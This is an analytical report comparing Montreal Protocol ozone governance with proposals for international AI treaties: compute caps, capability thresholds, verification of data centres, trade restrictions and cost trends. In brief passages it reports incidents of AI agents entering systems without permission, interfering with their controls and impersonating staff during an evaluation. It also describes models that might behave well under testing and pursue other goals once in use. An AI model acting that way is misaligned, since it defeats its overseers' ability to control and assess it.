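- Those with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards, such as outside testing and protection against theft.
- Those with tolerable but higher risk could be developed only in an international laboratory.
- Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

A scientific commission would keep updating its estimates of the risk from each type of system, and a political council would decide how much risk to accept. The Protocol's members divided the work between experts and governments in a similar way. Similar bodies already exist for AI. Thirty-three countries contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, but no government has to review its rules when a new edition appears, whereas the Protocol's members had to review theirs after each assessment.

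Cass-Beggs and colleagues also say that when scientists disagree, officials should take a reasonable range of risk estimates and act on the most conservative ones. This rule could have changed American ozone policy. In 1979 the National Research Council's range for eventual ozone loss went up to 28 percent, four times the estimate that had been enough to start the phase-out of CFC sprays. If EPA had planned for the top of the range, it would have found it harder to let its production cap lapse when the central estimate fell.

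Adopting a convention and then adding protocols does not guarantee results. Negotiators also took this approach to climate change, and emissions kept rising. Because AI is developing so quickly, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to adopt the proposed AI convention and its first protocol as soon as possible, with only a core group of countries if necessary, and improve them later.

### Limits that depend on tests

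Other proposals make restrictions depend on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have particular safeguards ready once a model reaches a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty based on this idea. Auditors would examine each model above a compute threshold, along with the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. It would base that decision on evidence about the model, not on the amount of compute.

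Proposals differ on how much computation should trigger scrutiny. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, suggest 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Miotti and Wasil would have members meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, which would make their treaty quicker to adjust than the Montreal Protocol.

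Proposals differ on what evidence should decide whether a model goes ahead. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti recommends starting from results that would clearly convince policymakers and then designing tests that could produce them, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The choice is again between weak and strong precaution. Righetti's approach could let a dangerous model go ahead while researchers prepare a convincing trial. Because no current test can certify that a model is safe, Miotti and Wasil's requirement could hold back a safe model indefinitely.

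*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. An if-then commitment that lets the developer judge whether the condition has been met has the same weakness as DuPont's old pledge to stop making CFCs, which never specified who would judge the data.

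In an online discussion of what AI policy can learn from climate policy, Schwab proposes legally binding capability thresholds that a model must clear before release. Schwab argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators to act on.

The history supports this only in part. By the 1990s, negotiators could compare schedules by how much equivalent chlorine each would leave in the stratosphere. But in 1987 they set the limits by fixing dates and percentages, not by tying them to an indicator reaching a set level. The cuts would happen automatically unless a large majority voted to stop them.

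A conditional AI rule has the opposite default, because it requires nothing until a test result triggers it. That seems reasonable for a technology with large benefits, provided that the tests detect a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it. If they miss it, regulators are again waiting for observed harm. A treaty could combine the two approaches by scheduling stricter requirements in advance and letting members cancel them if the tests are reassuring, but none of these proposals relies mainly on that design.

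### Trade with countries outside the agreement

The Protocol's trade restrictions have their closest counterpart in a plan by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would work as follows:

1. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. The standards might include licences for models above 10²⁴ FLOP and for large data centres.
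2. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
3. They would also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
4. To stay certified, a country might have to write both restrictions into its own law.

The last step makes enforcement the default, so countries that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules. Treaties are often weak because somebody has to find the political will to punish a violator, and this step is meant to address that. Trager and colleagues admit that it makes the agreement harder to start, and that the agreement might collapse if a few large markets left. Similarly, in Barrett and Dannenberg's model of trade restrictions, a country gains by joining only if enough others are already members.

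Trager and colleagues based their design mainly on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering, although their references include an article on compliance with the Montreal Protocol. In aviation, a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight but has no power to punish. The United States can bar airlines based in countries that fail to meet the agency's standards, and China and the European Union have related policies.

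The ozone record suggests that, of the two trade restrictions, the one on chip exports would work better. Customs officers could check for CFCs or for refrigerators that contained them, but the Protocol's experts judged it impractical to ban goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Most goods made with the help of AI raise the same difficulty, since a machine part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other. Chips are physical objects that come from a few manufacturers, so restricting their export is closer to the rules that worked for CFCs.

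The ozone treaty offered countries reasons to join besides the threat of lost trade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites its financial help and technology transfer to developing countries, and suggests similar arrangements so that AI safety measures do not put particular countries or companies at a disadvantage. Trager and colleagues propose similar help. Their organisation would monitor companies for governments that could not afford their own regulator, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology.

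### How to loosen the limits

Almost all of these proposals focus on imposing limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when countries should relax those limits, assuming that the NATO members and China have agreed to cap training compute. Finke compared nine earlier treaties, including the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty altogether.

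Finke recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions for safely resuming development. A country could leave in an emergency with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Members would therefore have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

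Each way of relaxing the cap has a drawback. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the wait preparing to race ahead. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with its verdict or see it as a threat to their sovereignty. Companies would also try to satisfy whatever condition the treaty named, whether or not doing so made AI safer.

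The Montreal Protocol is little help in designing a cap on AI that might be temporary. Its voting rules made it harder to cancel scheduled cuts than to deepen them, which suited chemicals that countries meant to give up permanently. The gene-splicing rules of the 1970s are a better precedent, because the NIH relaxed them in stages as researchers tested the danger.

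## Whether the conditions that helped with ozone hold for AI

A treaty on AI could copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rules, expert panels and trade restrictions and still fail, because those measures worked under favourable conditions. AI shares some of these conditions, mainly those that depend on chips and large data centres, but lacks others.

| Condition | Ozone | AI in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
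| A cheap first step | Spray cans used over half of American CFCs and had cheaper alternatives | Testing and reporting cost little but remove no hazard by themselves | Partial |
| A quantity to measure and cap | Tonnes of each chemical, weighted by harm | Training compute, which buys more ability every year | Partial |
| Visible warning before irreversible harm | A hole over a nearly empty continent | Incidents that did limited harm | Uncertain |
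| Independent monitoring | Anyone with an instrument could measure ozone | Outsiders can test released models, but need permission for unreleased ones | Weak |
| Substitutes | Few ready in 1987, most within a decade | Available for some uses, but not for the most advanced abilities | Weak |
| Few producers | Five American companies and a limited number abroad | A few leading developers and chip makers, with others close behind | Good, but short-lived |
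| Gain from acting alone | American benefits about 65 times the cost | Likely for security and testing, doubtful for limits | Partial |
| Military value | Low | High | Poor |
| Detection of breaches | Air samples exposed illegal CFC-11 after about five years | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Partial |
| Speed of revision against speed of change | Four-yearly reviews, with CFCs in the air growing 5 percent a year | Cost of a given ability falling about 13-fold a year | Poor |

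Replacing CFCs looks easier in hindsight than it did at the time. Chemical companies were winding down their search for replacements in the early 1980s, and electronics and refrigerator makers switched only once limits were coming. The industry was concentrated, though, with very few factories, and some people think ozone had too many advantages to be a useful guide for AI. When Dlal praised the Montreal Protocol in an online discussion, a commenter called it "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", citing the industry's structure and easy substitution.

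Some of the conditions in the table therefore depend partly on policy. Governments can pay for monitoring stations, and the prospect of limits can push companies to develop substitutes. But a treaty can't change other conditions, such as how long CFC-12 lasts in the air or whether a powerful AI model is useful to an army.

### Cheap steps and countable quantities

The best argument that a first step in regulating AI would be cheap is that few companies would have to take it. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can train frontier models, and that each does so only once or twice a year. These companies already assess risks while they plan a training run, so sharing the assessment with a government would cost them little extra.

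A safety report reduces danger only if somebody acts on it, whereas the ban on CFC sprays cut emissions directly. A closer counterpart to that ban would be to prohibit uses of AI that, like CFC hairspray, few people would miss. Koonin, who thinks a comprehensive AI treaty would be futile, accepts narrow agreements on systems that design biological or chemical weapons, attack the command systems of nuclear forces, or kill without meaningful human control. But spray cans were also the largest source of CFC emissions, while specialised weapons systems may be a small part of the AI hazard. A ban on systems designed for weapons would not cover a general model that can help design a vaccine, even though that model may contain much of the knowledge a weapon maker needs.

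Officials can measure the computing power used to train AI. Frontier training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and Belfield compares the resulting "detectability, quantifiability and concentration" to those of nuclear energy. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. A treaty could set a limit in FLOP, much as the Protocol set limits in weighted tonnes.

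A tonne of CFC-12 does about as much damage whichever year a factory makes it, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. As Finke acknowledges, a cap on training compute would therefore not pause AI development. The Protocol's original 50 percent cut was similar in that it slowed the growth of CFCs in the air without stopping it. But the cut needed to stop that growth could be calculated from a gas's lifetime, and no such formula exists for AI.

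Regulators could measure ability directly instead, but tests become less useful as AI improves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds that AI is advancing faster than the evaluations meant to measure it, and that the reliability of many standard tests is in doubt.

### AI incidents as warnings

During 2026 several AI developers disclosed incidents involving agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. Some agents entered computer systems without permission, and others interfered with the controls meant to restrain them. Many of the incidents happened during tests, and most did little direct harm. Outsiders reported cases too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a November 2026 report on its publications page, *Our latest work*, about agents that probed the group's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during another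 company's safety evaluation. The agents reached no private data.

These incidents resemble the ozone hole in some ways. Like the hole, they showed that something had gone wrong in the real world, not just in a computer model or a laboratory, and they mostly happened where they could do limited damage.

But the ozone hole was much stronger evidence than AI incidents are. Staff at Halley had measured ozone for almost thirty years, so they could see that a third of it had disappeared. AI incidents have no such baseline. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If agents did 4.6 times as many tasks and disclosed incidents doubled, disclosed incidents per task would have fallen by more than half. The count also depends on which incidents companies notice and choose to publish.

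The incidents seem closer to the balloon and laboratory measurements of the mid-1970s, which confirmed individual steps of the CFC theory before anyone had observed ozone loss. They show that capable agents sometimes do things their developers have forbidden, but not that this will lead to a catastrophe. Supporters of controls can reply that governments banned CFC sprays on roughly this kind of evidence.

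Sceptics reasonably point out that a developer can withdraw or retrain a faulty agent, while nobody could take CFCs back out of the air. Trial and error may well work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. It works less well once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because, as Koonin notes, people can copy these files in seconds and send them anywhere. Unlike CFC-12, which breaks down after about a century on average, the copies don't decay.

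It is also unclear whether a larger warning would come in time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that people cannot learn from a mistake that ends in extinction or permanent loss of control. The ozone hole appeared while the damage was still reversible, partly because industry had happened to use chlorine rather than bromine. One of the main disagreements among experts is whether AI will leave as much room for error.

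### Who can check

Ozone was also easy for outsiders to study. Britain, Japan and the United States could each measure it without asking a chemical company, and measuring it did not affect the result. With AI, anyone can test a released model, but developers decide who has access to unreleased models.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes systems that might appear to share their developers' goals during training, then pursue other goals once in use. If that can happen, a clean test result is weaker evidence than a normal ozone reading was.

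The closest AI equivalent to the Halley ozone record would be a fixed set of tests, repeated under the same conditions on every new model for years. A Dobson spectrophotometer from 1957 was still useful in 1984, but AI models eventually pass nearly all of the tests in a fixed set, and the results then stop being informative.

Outsiders can measure the AI industry more easily than they can measure its models. They can follow chip sales, prices and construction, and these records can expose a false report, as air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11.

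### What an inspector could find

Koonin disputes even this. Inspectors can find nuclear programmes because these need enrichment plants and rare materials, and biological weapons leave some traces, such as suspicious orders for DNA. In Koonin's view, AI leaves nothing to inspect. From outside, training a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on rented computers looks like running a weather forecast.

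That example is probably right, but it concerns a fairly small model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts. It estimates that only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Sites like these need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes checking such images against records of who bought the chips.

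Researchers have already done something similar without a treaty. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. The estimate is evidence against the claim that there is nothing to inspect.

Koonin's argument is stronger when it concerns what happens inside data centres. A data centre training a frontier model looks much like one running advertisements or answering questions. Belfield describes one proposed solution, in which auditors send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditors learn nothing else about its work. Unless rival governments come to trust a method like this, they could verify a limit on the size of data centres but not a limit on training.

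Clusters will also become harder to detect by their size. Chip performance per watt is rising about 1.6-fold a year, so in four years a cluster with the same performance as those 100,000 H100s would need about 20 megawatts instead of 130. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which makes inspections for hidden clusters less useful. According to the paper, whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip should remain effective even then.

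Chip smuggling is the nearest AI equivalent so far to the illegal CFC-11. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, despite American export controls. Both sides can cite this case, since smugglers evaded the controls and outsiders found evidence of it in public records.

The speed of detection matters most. Illegal CFC-11 production went on for about five years before scientists published their findings, and the harm was still modest. AI would allow much less time. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that governments must be able to detect and stop a forbidden project before it significantly changes the balance of power. A company has built a frontier data centre in about four months, and training takes months more, so a secret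 project could be finished within a year, too soon for a monitoring system as slow as the one for CFC-11 to catch it.

### Few producers, for about a year

Another participant in the discussion that Dlal started answered the "easy problem" objection by pointing out that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of frontier developers, all in one country. Belfield makes this argument more carefully, saying that regulators could focus on five to ten very large companies and that many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three firms. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

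The claim about a single country is out of date, or nearly so. Finke puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones, and Stanford HAI says the gap has almost completely closed. The estimates may differ because the first measures how long China takes to match a given American model and the second compares scores on the same date. On either estimate, an agreement that bound only American companies would soon have little effect.

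AI production also stays concentrated for less time than CFC production did. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Only a few companies can build the newest models, but about a year later many people can run one that scores as well on standard tests. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a weapon, controlling the leading producers delays it by roughly a year. Belfield acknowledges that much better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for regulating through chips.

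### Acting alone

In 1987 EPA could tell the American government that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost even if no other country did the same. Some AI rules would probably also benefit a country that adopted them alone. A country whose developers guard their models against theft protects its own lead. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company had security good enough to stop organised criminals or dishonest employees. Testing also protects a country's own people from faulty products.

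Limits on AI development are less likely than limits on CFCs to benefit a country that adopts them alone. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued at the same pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months, or perhaps longer because they have less computing power. EPA estimated that American action alone on CFCs would also only have postponed the ozone loss, but the delay itself would have prevented skin cancers. A seven-month delay in AI would help only if people used the time to make it safer.

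Koonin writes that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not." He expects unilateral limits to do harm by holding back the more accountable side, because democracies would comply openly while governments with secret research programmes would comply only if they chose to.

The ozone record mostly supports that last claim, but it also shows that a treaty can make staying out expensive. Countries outside the Protocol risked losing trade in CFCs and products containing them. Belfield proposes a similar restriction for AI, under which only countries with certified AI rules could import advanced chips, and Stewart reports that China is more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions. This pressure might work on many countries, but hardly on the United States, which controls much of the supply. The United States was already pressing for an ozone treaty in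 1987, and an AI agreement would likewise depend on the leading country deciding to limit itself.

### Military value

Unlike CFCs, AI may have a great deal to do with national power. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology unless another technology could do the same job.

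The apparent exceptions are limits on weapons that seemed to offer major powers little at the time. These powers agreed to ban biological weapons, but they already had nuclear ones, and British analysts judged that biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons from space, where neither superpower then thought them useful. The United States accepted limits on missile defences when these hardly worked, and withdrew when they began to look practical.

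Ozone regulation is not a counterexample. Armed forces used halons to fight fires and bought electronics cleaned with CFC-113, but they gave up both chemicals as replacements became available.

The historical pattern leaves some room for agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear warheads once each could retaliate after any attack, because additional warheads then added little. Governments might likewise limit AI if more capable models stopped bringing much military advantage, though Emery-Xu and colleagues say nobody can yet know whether that will happen. They also note that companies lead AI development today, and companies have to obey the law in a way that states do not. But Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that governments will continue to play a minor role, and the June 2026 order that lets the director of the NSA decide which models need attention suggests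 they were right.

They also worry that a cap could make a race worse. It would keep rivals close together, so more of them would be within reach of a decisive advance and tempted to cheat. Nothing comparable happened with CFCs, because no country gained power over another by making more of them.

### What could replace a frontier model

Koonin's last objection is that restraint is "probably unsustainable" because people who benefit from AI through better diagnoses, new drugs and higher crop yields would oppose any lasting limit. CFCs were useful too, but governments could phase them out because companies found other ways to keep food cold and clean circuit boards. So both this objection and the military one depend on whether there could be a safer substitute for a frontier model.

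The harm from CFCs was easier to separate from their usefulness, because chlorine did the damage and engineers could find refrigerants without it. In a frontier model, the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them.

For some purposes, people could use narrow systems built for one job, such as reading medical scans or forecasting the weather. This would follow the approach of the Protocol's technology panel, which divided the problem by use, and it might preserve many of the benefits that Koonin lists. But narrow systems can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small American drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules and within a few hours had found 40,000 possibilities, including a known nerve agent.

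People could also keep using the general models that already exist. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI study, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of scoring 75 percent on a demanding science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under eighteen months. A limit on more capable models would not take a diagnostic tool away from any hospital, and the tools already in use could keep getting cheaper. That seems the best reply to Koonin, because people usually defend a benefit they have more fiercely than one they might get later.

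The companies that build frontier models would defend the future benefits of newer models, and they have a lot of money at stake. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. DuPont found it easier to abandon CFCs because they were not especially profitable. A government that feared a rival's newer model would also not accept an older one as a substitute.

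The closest equivalent to a chlorine-free refrigerant would be a frontier model that its developers could show to be safe. Finke describes research that would extract the algorithms a model has learned and then prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Emery-Xu and colleagues imagine a future in which developers can make one class of systems reliably follow their intentions. Governments would then have little reason to build anything else for a modest gain in ability. If the gain were large, militaries would probably not accept the safer systems as a substitute.

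Nobody can yet buy such a model, but nobody could buy a refrigerator that ran on HFC-134a either when governments agreed in London to end CFC production. The prospect of limits sped up research on CFC substitutes, and it might do the same for AI. However, AI researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a frontier model is safe, whereas AT&T's engineers knew how to tell whether a circuit board was clean. Despite his doubts about limits, Koonin wants public money for interpretability research, the study of what a model has learned and how it will behave, because private companies do too little of it.

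### A four-year review of a technology that changes monthly

The Protocol's members had to review their limits at least every four years. That was often enough for CFCs, because at a growth rate of 5 percent a year, the amount in the air rises by about 22 percent in four years.

Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on standard AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year. Over four years that comes to:

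13 × 13 × 13 × 13 = 28,561

This is a fall of about 28,600-fold, so AI use that cost $1 million just after one review would cost about $35 by the next. Any rule that relies on cost to keep an ability out of most people's hands would be obsolete well before the next review. For the cost to fall no more than tenfold between reviews, officials would have to meet about every eleven months.

The figure of 28,600 is probably too high for any single ability, because the decline slows with age. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other researchers get different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics tests. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured posted prices across 86 providers and adjusted them for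 quality, which gave a fall of only about twofold a year. The table shows how much these differences matter after four years:

| What is measured | Yearly fall in cost | Fall over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Average over test scores of all ages | 13-fold | 28,600-fold |
| A new ability, if the decline slows evenly for two years and then holds steady | 75-fold at first, then 4.7-fold | about 7,800-fold |
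| An ability that is already two years old | 4.7-fold | about 490-fold |
| The slower of the two mathematics tests | 3.23-fold | about 110-fold |
| Quality-adjusted prices across the market | 2.1-fold | about 19-fold |

Zhu's figure is lower partly because it covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can do the job. The cheapest model is the better guide for a regulator worried about misuse, since a criminal would choose it. But test questions differ from real work, and Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate much more text while they reason. A threshold based on the cost of finishing a long, practical task might therefore last longer than the test scores suggest.

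The example also doesn't apply directly to thresholds for training compute, like the one in the EU's AI Act, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using a model, not of training it. How quickly training thresholds go out of date depends on how quickly training methods improve.

A threshold defined by ability does not become outdated in this way. If a model can help an amateur make a weapon, that ability still matters however cheap the model becomes. The rule attached to the threshold may still need to change, because an ability that costs $1 million to use poses a different problem from one that costs $35. Regulators would also have to keep adding tests as models gain new abilities. The best score on Epoch AI's combined index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Four years at that pace would add 56 points, over five times the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September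 2024 and its o3 of April 2025.

The Protocol's members moved faster than they had to, changing their schedules five times in the 1990s. Even a two-year cycle would span a 169-fold fall at AI's average rate. Frequent meetings would help, but governments need time to negotiate. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that rules made too early may not fit the risks that appear.

A compute threshold that fell automatically every year, like the Protocol's limits, could keep up with the technology even when negotiators fell behind. If training methods improved more slowly than expected, the threshold would start to cover harmless models, and members would have to notice and vote to correct it.
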